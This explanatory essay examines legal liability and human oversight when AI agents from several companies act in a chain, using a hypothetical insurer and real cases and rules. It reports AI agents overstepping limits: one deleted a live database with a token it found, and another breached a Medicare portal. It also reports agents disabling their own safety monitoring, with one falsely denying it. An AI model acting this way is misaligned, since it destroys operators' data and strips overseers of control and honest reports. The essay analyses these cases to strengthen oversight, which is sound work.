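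Blame can be hard to divide even when people chose every product involved. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to fix a credential problem there when it found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS could blame the agent, the model or the cloud service that accepted the deletion, and all three suppliers could ask why the agent was able to read the token.

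### Product liability and component parts

US product liability law lets an injured person sue any company in a product's supply chain over a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings, usually without proving negligence. But it covers only products, and Gabison and Xian point out that courts decide case by case whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, the injured person normally has to prove negligence. They think AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

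If a court does treat the agents as products, it has a rule for parts made by different companies. The company that sells the finished product answers for all of it. The maker of a part is liable only in two situations:

- The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The maker took a substantial part in designing the component into the finished product, and this made the finished product defective.

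A company that sells sound brakes for small cars is therefore not liable if a manufacturer fits them to a lorry without consulting it.

If company B's agent misread a clear invoice, company B's product may have been defective. But if company A's agent sent only the photographs of the kitchen floor, and company B's agent described them correctly, the fault would lie in how the two agents worked together. Srinivasan doubts that the rule would work here, because it assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. Company A never specified company B's agent, so a court would have to decide whether company A "assembled" anything.

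This seems a smaller problem for claims against company A than Srinivasan suggests. Company A sold a product that chooses its own parts, so a court could treat the method of choosing as part of the design. The court could also ask whether company A warned the insurer that files might go to companies the insurer had never heard of. *Agentic AI Part II*, an analysis by the US law firm FKKS, predicts claims that AI vendors failed to warn deployers about foreseeable risks. Company B is harder to hold liable if its agent worked properly, since it could hardly have helped to design a combination it knew nothing about.

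None of this would help the policyholder much, because product liability generally covers injuries and property damage, not purely financial losses. It matters more to the cyclist hit by a delivery robot that relies on several companies' agents.

### Several wrongdoers and one loss

If several companies wrongly contribute to the same harm, a court can make each of them liable for all of it, which is called joint and several liability. Suppose three companies are equally to blame for £90,000 of injuries to the cyclist, and one of them is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the cyclist would receive £60,000. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the full £90,000 from either solvent company, which can then recover half of it from the other.

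Gabison and Xian expect joint liability to appeal to courts when several companies' agents are involved, because dividing the loss by each company's contribution would be complicated and require competing experts. Joint liability would also give the makers of agents lower in the chain a reason to improve them, whereas making only the orchestrating agent's developer pay would not.

However, joint liability applies only to companies that are each legally at fault or otherwise liable. In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. Both hunters had been careless, so the only uncertainty was who had caused the injury. With the document-reading agent, it may be unclear whether anyone at company B was careless.

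A court could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, by treating the use of combined agents as an unusually risky activity, like handling dynamite. Gabison and Xian raise this possibility, but it seems unlikely for now. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

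### Contract claims passed down the chain

The policyholder can sue the insurer under the policy without mentioning AI. The insurer can then claim against company A under their contract, and company A can claim against company B if they have a contract. In principle, the loss ends up with whichever company failed to do what it had promised.

In practice, the insurer will probably bear much of the loss itself. It cannot recover the value of the valid claim, because it would have owed that money even if every agent had worked perfectly. Its loss is the cost of correcting the error. In an invented example, the insurer spends £150,000 on reopening files and compensating people for the delay. Company A's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, or £40,000. Company B charges pennies per document and limits its liability to £500.

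| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | £150,000 | £40,000 | £110,000 |
| Company A | £40,000 | £500 | £39,500 |
| Company B | £500 | £0 | £500 |

The result would be the same if company B's agent had caused every error. Companies A and B may also have no contract except standard terms that one agent accepted on the other company's website and that nobody at either company has read. A court might well hold company A to those terms, since companies already make binding contracts through automated systems.

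Gabison and Xian say developers want such limits because they cannot predict how customers will use their agents and so cannot estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian favour dividing the risk by contract, but only once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when a contract does not cover the matter. The limits bind only the companies that agreed to them. They do not bind consumers or regulators, as FKKS notes in a passage quoted in Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

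### When a software company is the legal agent

The company that supplies an AI agent can be a legal agent, although the AI agent itself cannot. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the main test of this idea. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability.

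In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' legal agent. Federal discrimination laws apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer, and Mobley had alleged that employers handed Workday part of the job of rejecting candidates. Under this theory the agent is Workday itself, although Competition Policy International describes the screening tool as the agent. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

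That is still undecided. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people with similar age claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). On 10 November, the company asked her to break up the age group and to reject proposed classes that it says could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). The hearing on breaking up the group is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

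If the same reasoning applied to the insurance chain, company A would be the insurer's legal agent. Company B might then be a subagent, and company A would have to answer to the insurer for company B's conduct. That would fill much of the gap left by the rule that AI agents owe no duties. However, the discrimination laws in *Mobley* expressly cover agents, whereas a legal agent that fails its principal does not usually owe outsiders compensation for that failure alone. Company A would also argue that it sold software and never agreed to act for the insurer, and company B can hardly have agreed to act for an insurer it had never heard of.

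Srinivasan sees another obstacle in vicarious liability, which she says requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions. The usual rule is less strict, since employers can be liable even for acts they have forbidden. The greater difficulty is that the document-reading agent cannot commit a tort.

### What the statutes settle

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills.

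Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of several companies loses the defence that its agent acted independently. The law seems to remove that defence for all of them, because its wording covers everyone who developed, modified or used the system. But it does not settle how to divide the loss. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or should pay less because another company was at fault.

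Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the same excuse at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He compared AI agents to ordinary tools, which nobody treats as the culprit for carrying out an instruction. Hennis's *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026) notes that Reuters took this to be about developers who instruct agents, whereas PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) applied it to businesses that use them. Both readings are possible because both kinds of company give instructions. The claims handler told company A's agent to clear the files, company A wrote that agent's standing instructions, and the agent wrote the request to company B's agent. Ferguson was speaking at a conference, so his remarks do not bind anyone.

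The EU's AI Act goes further by giving developers and deployers separate duties, though only for systems that it classes as high-risk:

- Under Article 14, developers must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override or stop it.
- Under Article 26, deployers must follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
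- Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

In 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling home insurance claims, so an insurer in the EU could use the agents in this example without Article 14 or 26 applying.

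Article 25 also requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the developer needs. This would be very hard to satisfy if an orchestrating agent could pick any supplier it found, so developers may have to limit their agents to suppliers that have already signed. That would prevent many unknown combinations. But the Act is enforced mainly through regulators, and it does not set out how courts should divide compensation.

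The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market from that date. It confirms that software is a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects without proof of fault. Hennis notes that a company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

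The directive makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component that someone else connects to its product, if the manufacturer authorised the connection or consented to it. Company A probably consented in general terms when it built an agent to call other companies' agents, though no court has decided this. If companies A and B are both liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it.

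The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work, so PocketOS could not have used it for the loss of a business database. It also does not cover a refused insurance claim, and it does not apply in Great Britain.

Legislators can also decide who pays first. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the motor insurer compensates people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The European think tank interface suggests UK law on automated vehicles as a model for AI agents because it moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers. The comparison is limited because an AI agent may lack the registration number and compulsory insurer that a car has.

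### Whether developers escape too easily

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. The insurance chain supports this concern, because the policyholder can easily sue the insurer but has a doubtful claim against company A and almost none against the company that trained the model inside A's agent.

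Developers reply that deployers control how people use AI. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute. It says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, so it cannot easily know what all of them do with it. Ferguson took a similar view in 2024, when he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson objected to penalising a developer for other people's possible misuse of its product. The FTC later withdrew the order.

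This is a good reply when the deployer made the decision that caused the harm, for example if the insurer let the orchestrating agent send refusals without review. But the insurer did not choose company B's agent and may have had no way to block it. Company A wrote the rules for choosing, and could have tested the available agents or restricted its own agent to a list of approved ones. Gabison and Xian similarly argue that users may be unable to spot or fix a defect, so it can be cheaper for the developer to prevent the harm. Proposals to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible rest on the same reasoning.

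The developer of the underlying model has a better case. It may know company A only as a customer account, and the same model may work without trouble in thousands of other products. Its case is weaker if its own tests showed that the model ignores contrary evidence and it did not tell its customers.

### Why proof depends on records of each handoff

All of these claims depend on knowing what one agent sent to the next. The same refusal letter could come from very different events:

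| What the records show | Whose conduct to examine |
|---|---|
| Company A's agent sent the whole file, and company B's agent misread the invoice | Company B's, for its design and testing, and company A's, for relying on it |
| Company A's agent sent only the photographs, and company B's agent described them correctly | Company A's |
| Company B's agent reported the invoice, and company A's agent left it out | Company A's |
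| Both agents reported the invoice, and the handler approved the refusal anyway | The handler's and the insurer's |

Without those records, the policyholder has only the letter. Srinivasan argues that a claimant would find it nearly impossible to prove which agent caused the harm, and that a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault. She wants regulators to require a record of each handoff that shows which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Technical standards for some of this already exist, but no general rule requires companies to use them.

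In *Mobley*, whether an applicant can be part of the group bringing the age discrimination claim can depend on such records. Applicants must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. An applicant who received only a rejection email cannot rebut this, because Workday or the employer holds any records.

Records can also undermine a company's defence. Ferguson said that when companies had described AI systems as acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems following instructions someone had given them. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to work as an unofficial federal standard, requiring companies to show who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

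Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way for courts to use this evidence. In their main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates subagents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's general request seems too remote from the copying. Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, then use it to trace the harm back to human choices. An agent's built-in safety measures, for example, would count as evidence of how careful its developer had been. The method could help a judge organise a complicated case, but the graph will be incomplete where records are missing.

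Good records may not show who is responsible. Chen and colleagues found that automated methods usually miss the decisive step even when the records are complete. A log also shows what an agent did, but not whether its developer was careless. To prove carelessness, the claimant needs company A's test results and its rules for choosing other agents.

Courts sometimes help claimants who cannot get such evidence. Gabison and Xian suggest that if a system is too opaque, judges may infer carelessness from the harm itself. Traditionally, the claimant must show that the defendant alone controlled whatever went wrong, which is difficult when three companies were involved. The California Supreme Court relaxed that requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. It allowed the inference against the doctors and nurses who had looked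 after him while he was unconscious, leaving them to explain what had happened. The policyholder likewise knows little about what passed between the agents, but courts have seldom extended *Ybarra* beyond medicine.

Claimants get more dependable help from the Product Liability Directive. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Missing records are therefore a risk for the company under the directive, whereas under ordinary negligence rules they mostly hurt the claimant.

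How long companies keep the records also matters. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while a policyholder in England normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. If company B deletes its logs after six months and the policyholder complains a month later, the insurer may have to pay without being able to show whose agent overlooked the invoice.

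## How companies supervise agents today

An insurer cannot recover logs that company B has already deleted, so it has to arrange its supervision before anything goes wrong. Companies mainly use six tools for this, and each binds different people or AI agents in the chain:

| Tool | Whom it binds | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A named human owner | The owner | The claims manager answers for what the orchestrating agent does |
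| Permissions limited to the task | The AI agent | The orchestrating agent can draft letters but not send them |
| Approval before irreversible actions | The AI agent and the approver | The handler approves each refusal |
| Agent identity and logs | Everyone who gives or carries out an instruction | A record shows which agent read the invoice, and for whom |
| Automated monitors | The AI agent | Software flags a refusal that has no assessor's report |
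| The power to halt | The AI agent and whoever can stop it | The head of claims can stop all letters at once |

All six appear in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA launched the framework in January and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

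The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a similar effort in February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what regulators and buyers expect.

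### Limited permissions and human approval

IMDA advises companies to build limits into software instead of relying on instructions. Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, does this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits.

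By default, the drugmaker MSD confines AI agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own systems, which can help with the problem of unknown suppliers. A similar rule would have stopped company A's agent from passing the insurer's files to company B, but the insurer would also have lost the benefit of anything company B's agent did better.

Some actions are too useful to ban and too risky to leave to an agent. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of request to its IT department on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

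- An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

On these questions, refusing an insurance claim belongs at least in the middle tier. A wrong refusal can do serious harm that is hard to undo, but a person can review the file first.

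Approvals can also expire. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy requests approval again if a command resembles an approved one but looks riskier. This helps prevent the agent from using an old permission for something its user never considered.

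A company also has to decide who may approve AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed the coverage, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. The reports are weak evidence that AI-written code caused the outages. The reported rule would still make sense because experienced programmers catch more silent errors than beginners, but AI agents can produce changes much faster than senior engineers can read them.

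When agents ask for access too often, people learn to click "allow" without thinking, which defeats the purpose of asking for approval. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares this to a known attack in which criminals keep sending login requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one. The insurer's records might show that the handler approved 40 letters in a day, but not whether the handler had read any of them.

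### Identities and logs

Many people let an AI agent use their own login because it is the quickest way to get started. The records then don't show whether the person or the agent took an action. If the orchestrating agent used the handler's login to send a refusal, the handler might have trouble proving that the agent sent it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

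IMDA similarly recommends that a company keep a central list of its agents and link each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A link to a supervising agent is enough only if the company can trace that agent to a person, because an AI agent cannot be held accountable for another. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when agents create other agents.

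NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) is planning a project on these problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company could keep tamper-proof logs and trace each action back to a human's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE is still inviting comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

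Even if the project succeeds, its first stage will exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues want to begin inside organisations, where companies have more control over agents and the systems they use. That is a reasonable start, but it leaves out the handoff from company A to company B, where the policyholder would have the most trouble finding out what happened.

### Monitors and the power to halt

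Companies use software to monitor agents that work too fast for people to read every step. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company said a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

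OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the company's safeguards between research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Once someone orders a research job to halt, the system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 9 November, the company had announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

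An agent can do a lot even in 35 seconds. Knight Capital's faulty trading software lost an average of roughly $6 million in that time. The 35 seconds also start only at the order to stop, and most of Knight's loss came from the delay before anyone stopped the software. An automatic halt avoids that delay if the monitor recognises the problem. IMDA usefully adds that, when a person has to approve an action, the system should refuse it if it cannot reach that person.

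OpenAI has also argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue reinforcement learning (training by reward) on their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company is still working towards a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk.

These measures bind the developer and its staff. The insurer cannot halt the model inside company A's agent, but it can cut off the agent's access to the insurer's claims system. The insurer should check that it can do this without company A's help.

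### How programmers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 programmers who used AI agents at work. The programmers described four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving the agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of files that it must never delete.
- They planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces.
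- They occasionally watched the agent while it worked.
- They reviewed the result, which was the kind of oversight they discussed most.

Most participants never made a point of watching an agent's reasoning as it worked. Some used indirect signs of trouble, such as a task that took unusually long. When participants did notice an agent going wrong, their attempts to correct it often failed. One participant said that redirecting the agent did not work, which meant stopping it, rewriting the request and starting again.

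The researchers suggest that dividing work into small tasks made constant monitoring seem unnecessary. That was a sensible choice, but it limits what the study can show about larger jobs. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and by February 2026 NIST was describing agents that could work on their own for hours.

Reviewing was hard because participants had not written the code themselves. If they asked the agent to fix one mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Some were still very thorough. One said of serious projects, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Many others used shortcuts:

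| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| They judged the work by the agent's plan | The agent may not have followed the plan |
| They trusted code that passed its tests | The tests may not cover the error |
| They skimmed the results and the agent's explanations | A subtle error can look normal |
| They trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects | They knew too little to spot a mistake |

One participant gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed, although AI models often make the same mistakes. Another released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

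The study describes what people said they did, so it cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' company. They were experienced users with generous resources, so a claims handler with less training and 40 files a day would probably rely on shortcuts at least as much.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems get worse with time. Their argument has four steps:

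1. Someone has to oversee an agent while it works, because tests cannot cover everything it might do and a review of its output misses some errors.
2. The person doing this is usually also trying to get a job done. They face a stream of approval requests and more information than they can read, so they begin to approve without thinking.
3. As the agent does more of the work, the person practises less and loses the skills needed to judge it.
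4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, models may learn to produce plans that tired people readily accept.

The third step comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An automated system leaves its operator with the rare, difficult cases but removes the everyday practice that would prepare the operator for them. At the insurer, a handler who has not assessed a claim unaided for two years may no longer recognize a slow leak.

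The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Research on automation has long found that people accept wrong suggestions and lose track of what a system is doing. The evidence that using AI erodes skills is newer and less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an early study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and the finding does not show that anyone permanently lost a skill. The paper calls the fourth step a "potential" feedback loop and does not report observing it in a deployed agent.

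It also cites the programmers' shortcuts as evidence. That study interviewed each person once, so it cannot show whether their oversight had declined. The two papers also share an author, Samir Passi. The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" therefore overstates the evidence, but there is good evidence that people who mostly approve an agent's work are poorly placed to notice when it goes wrong.

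Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it is still working. They also answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, noting that explanations can be wrong and that a tired person may not read them.

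The last objection is that developers will align AI systems so well with people's wishes that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such progress, and that training on users' preferences could reward agreeable, confident answers that discourage checking. This reply is persuasive for now, but it would be weaker if errors became so rare that human reviewers caught almost nothing.

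Proposed remedies include having people record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers find them.

IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent, but a low rate may mean either that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is good. Planted errors would solve this problem. Suppose that 2% of the agent's refusals are wrong and a handler reviews 50 in a month. Even a handler who never missed an error would have a 36% chance of finding nothing to overrule. If the insurer planted five wrong refusals and the handler approved all five, that would suggest much more clearly that the handler was approving everything. The insurer would have to make sure that none of these letters reached a customer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that staff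 may also object to the surveillance.

### Three incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

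The limits on the agent did not keep it out of the portal, but the longest failure was in reporting the breach to the government. If OpenAI did not notice the breach for months, its monitoring was inadequate. If its staff knew earlier and waited, they made much the same mistake as the executives at Salomon Brothers. Either way, the people responsible for the portal could not respond during the delay. A named owner at OpenAI would have helped only if that person's duties included warning people outside the company.

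In the second incident, which OpenAI described on 20 October, its agents in two cases treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, so both the instruction down the chain and the report back up failed. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

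The agents' motives matter for predicting what they will do next, but the same precautions apply whatever those motives are. An agent should not be able to control the system that monitors it, and its supervisor should rely on logs that the agent cannot change. Clearer instructions would help less, because nobody can list every act that a routine request does not authorise.

In the third incident, people passed on errors they could have found with a simple search. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the federal employment department, which was paying about A$440,000 for a review of its system for penalising jobseekers. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the errors after the department had published the report.

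Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. By then, the false references had gone uncaught at two handoffs, from Deloitte to the department and from the department to the public. Limiting the AI model's permissions would not have prevented the errors, because the model only had to produce text. Someone had to look up the references, as courts expect lawyers to do.

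### Whether one person should own each agent

The main argument for naming one owner is that when several people share responsibility, it can easily happen that none of them acts, as at Salomon Brothers. If the insurer names the claims manager as the orchestrating agent's owner, the handler knows whom to tell about a wrong refusal, and the manager cannot assume that the head of technology is dealing with it.

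The objection is that the owner may have no power over the agent and end up as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, several programmers felt they had little control over how their agents worked. One said that another team had set up the agent and probably chosen its model. That programmer could review the results but not change the system that produced them.

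IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divides these jobs among several people. For an agent system that drafts internal reports, a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use a draft must check and approve it. This is more realistic than expecting one person to do everything. But the owner is accountable for a system that another team controls, so the arrangement works only if that team has to act on the owner's requests.

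The objection is therefore a reason to choose the owner carefully rather than leave the position empty. The claims handler would be a poor choice because a handler can reject a letter but cannot change the agent or the daily target. The claims manager would be better if the insurer let them suspend the agent without first asking the head of claims or company A. The insurer could test this by having the manager stop the agent on an ordinary working day and timing how long it takes.

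The owner must also be willing to stop the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its work, and that employers should remove targets that discourage scrutiny. A claims manager whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog by June would lose money by suspending the agent in May. The insurer would have to change the bonus or give someone without that bonus the power to stop the agent.

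## How much oversight each link should bear

Even if the claims manager owns the orchestrating agent and can stop it, somebody has to decide how much of its work each person should check. If the handler, the claims manager and the head of claims all read every refusal, the insurer pays three people to do the same check. But if each reads only what someone else has flagged, they might all leave the file with the plumber's invoice unopened.

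Some researchers and lawyers propose a check at every handoff. Others propose deciding in advance who has to answer for a failure, and letting that person or company work out how much checking is worthwhile.

### Checking the next link's checks

Tomašev and colleagues propose recursive checking, in which each link checks the next link's work and how well that link checked the one below it. The orchestrating agent would verify the document-reading agent's report and sign a record of the check. The handler would then review the orchestrating agent's letter and that record.

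The scheme suits chains that cross company boundaries, because only neighbouring links have to deal with each other. The insurer has no contract with company B, and company A may not want to reveal its suppliers. An independent body could certify that company A's checks are sound. Tomašev and colleagues also want delegators to keep dividing a task until someone can verify each part, so that nobody accepts work they cannot check.

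The main weakness is that the handler may learn only that a check took place. One sample report in the paper lists a smaller task as complete, with a quality score of 0.87. The orchestrating agent could attach a similar score to the report of a slow leak after comparing it with the photographs but not the invoice. To test the check, the insurer could give the agents some files with known contradictions and count how many they flag, which would take much less work than rereading every file.

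Checks also add delay and computing costs, so agents that compete on price have a reason to skip them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good. They want mandatory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data.

For long chains, they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. Since an AI agent cannot be liable, the company behind it would have to accept the liability. Before calling company B's agent, for example, company A would either guarantee the result or have its agent ask the handler for permission. The reasoning is that a user cannot realistically audit an agent several handoffs away, so one company should be liable for the rest of the chain.

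Both options can fail. A guarantee from a small start-up is worth little if one bad month of wrong refusals would bankrupt it. If Company A instead refuses to guarantee anything and has its agent ask every time, the handler may end up approving the requests without reading them.

Firebreaks therefore make the most sense when used sparingly. The paper calls for stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, so the insurer might put one just before a refusal goes out and let the agents read documents without interruption.

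### Deciding in advance who answers

Srinivasan suggests three possible rules for agents from several companies. Legislators could make the companies jointly liable, divide the loss according to fault, or presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. She does not choose among them.

Under the presumption, Company A would have to show that someone else was mainly to blame, and a claimant would not have to prove which agent misread the invoice. Company A wrote the rules its agent uses to pick other agents, and it would have a strong reason to keep records, because gaps would hurt its defence.

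But company A never chose company B's agent, and may not have foreseen what the two agents would do together. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that an agent can cause harm in ways its user did not fully choose and its developer did not specifically foresee. The paper would apply ordinary product liability if people used the agent purely as a tool, and the control test for independent contractors if they planned the work with it.

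Company A could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that company B had hidden a known defect. Company A should not be able to rebut it just by showing that it did not foresee the exact combination of agents. When agents choose one another while running, a company will nearly always be able to show this, so accepting it as a defence would leave the presumption with almost no effect.

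Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review, which would place those duties on the insurer. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would examine everyone from the company that set the model's training objective to the user who typed the request, and would assign each more responsibility the more specific their intentions and the more foreseeable the harm.

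Hilbert's approach seems fairer when the evidence is good, but he acknowledges that it is still unclear who owes what share when many people and companies build one system. A presumption at least gives a court an answer when the evidence is insufficient, and Hilbert's questions could help the court decide whether company A has rebutted it.

A policyholder might want an explanation as well as compensation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that whoever sets an agent's aims owes an explanation for harm within the scope of their role, even if they were not at fault. They call this "strict moral answerability", which is separate from blame and does not settle who should pay.

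The main example is a research leader whose AI secretary declines meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. Reading every message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, and reading a few would not reveal the pattern. The leader should therefore set the agent's purposes, limits and priorities beforehand, specify when it should consult her, and revise these instructions after looking at the results. A student who misses out can ask her to explain. She may be able to justify the pattern, or she may have an excuse or owe an apology. She has to answer even if she could not have foreseen this particular harm, because she could have taken precautions against harm of that type.

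This is hard to apply to a chain. The paper expressly leaves out cases with several agents, several people sharing oversight, or an institution in charge. At the insurer, four parties helped set the agent's aims: the board set the deadline, the claims manager set the daily target, the handler wrote "Clear these files", and company A wrote the agent's standing instructions.

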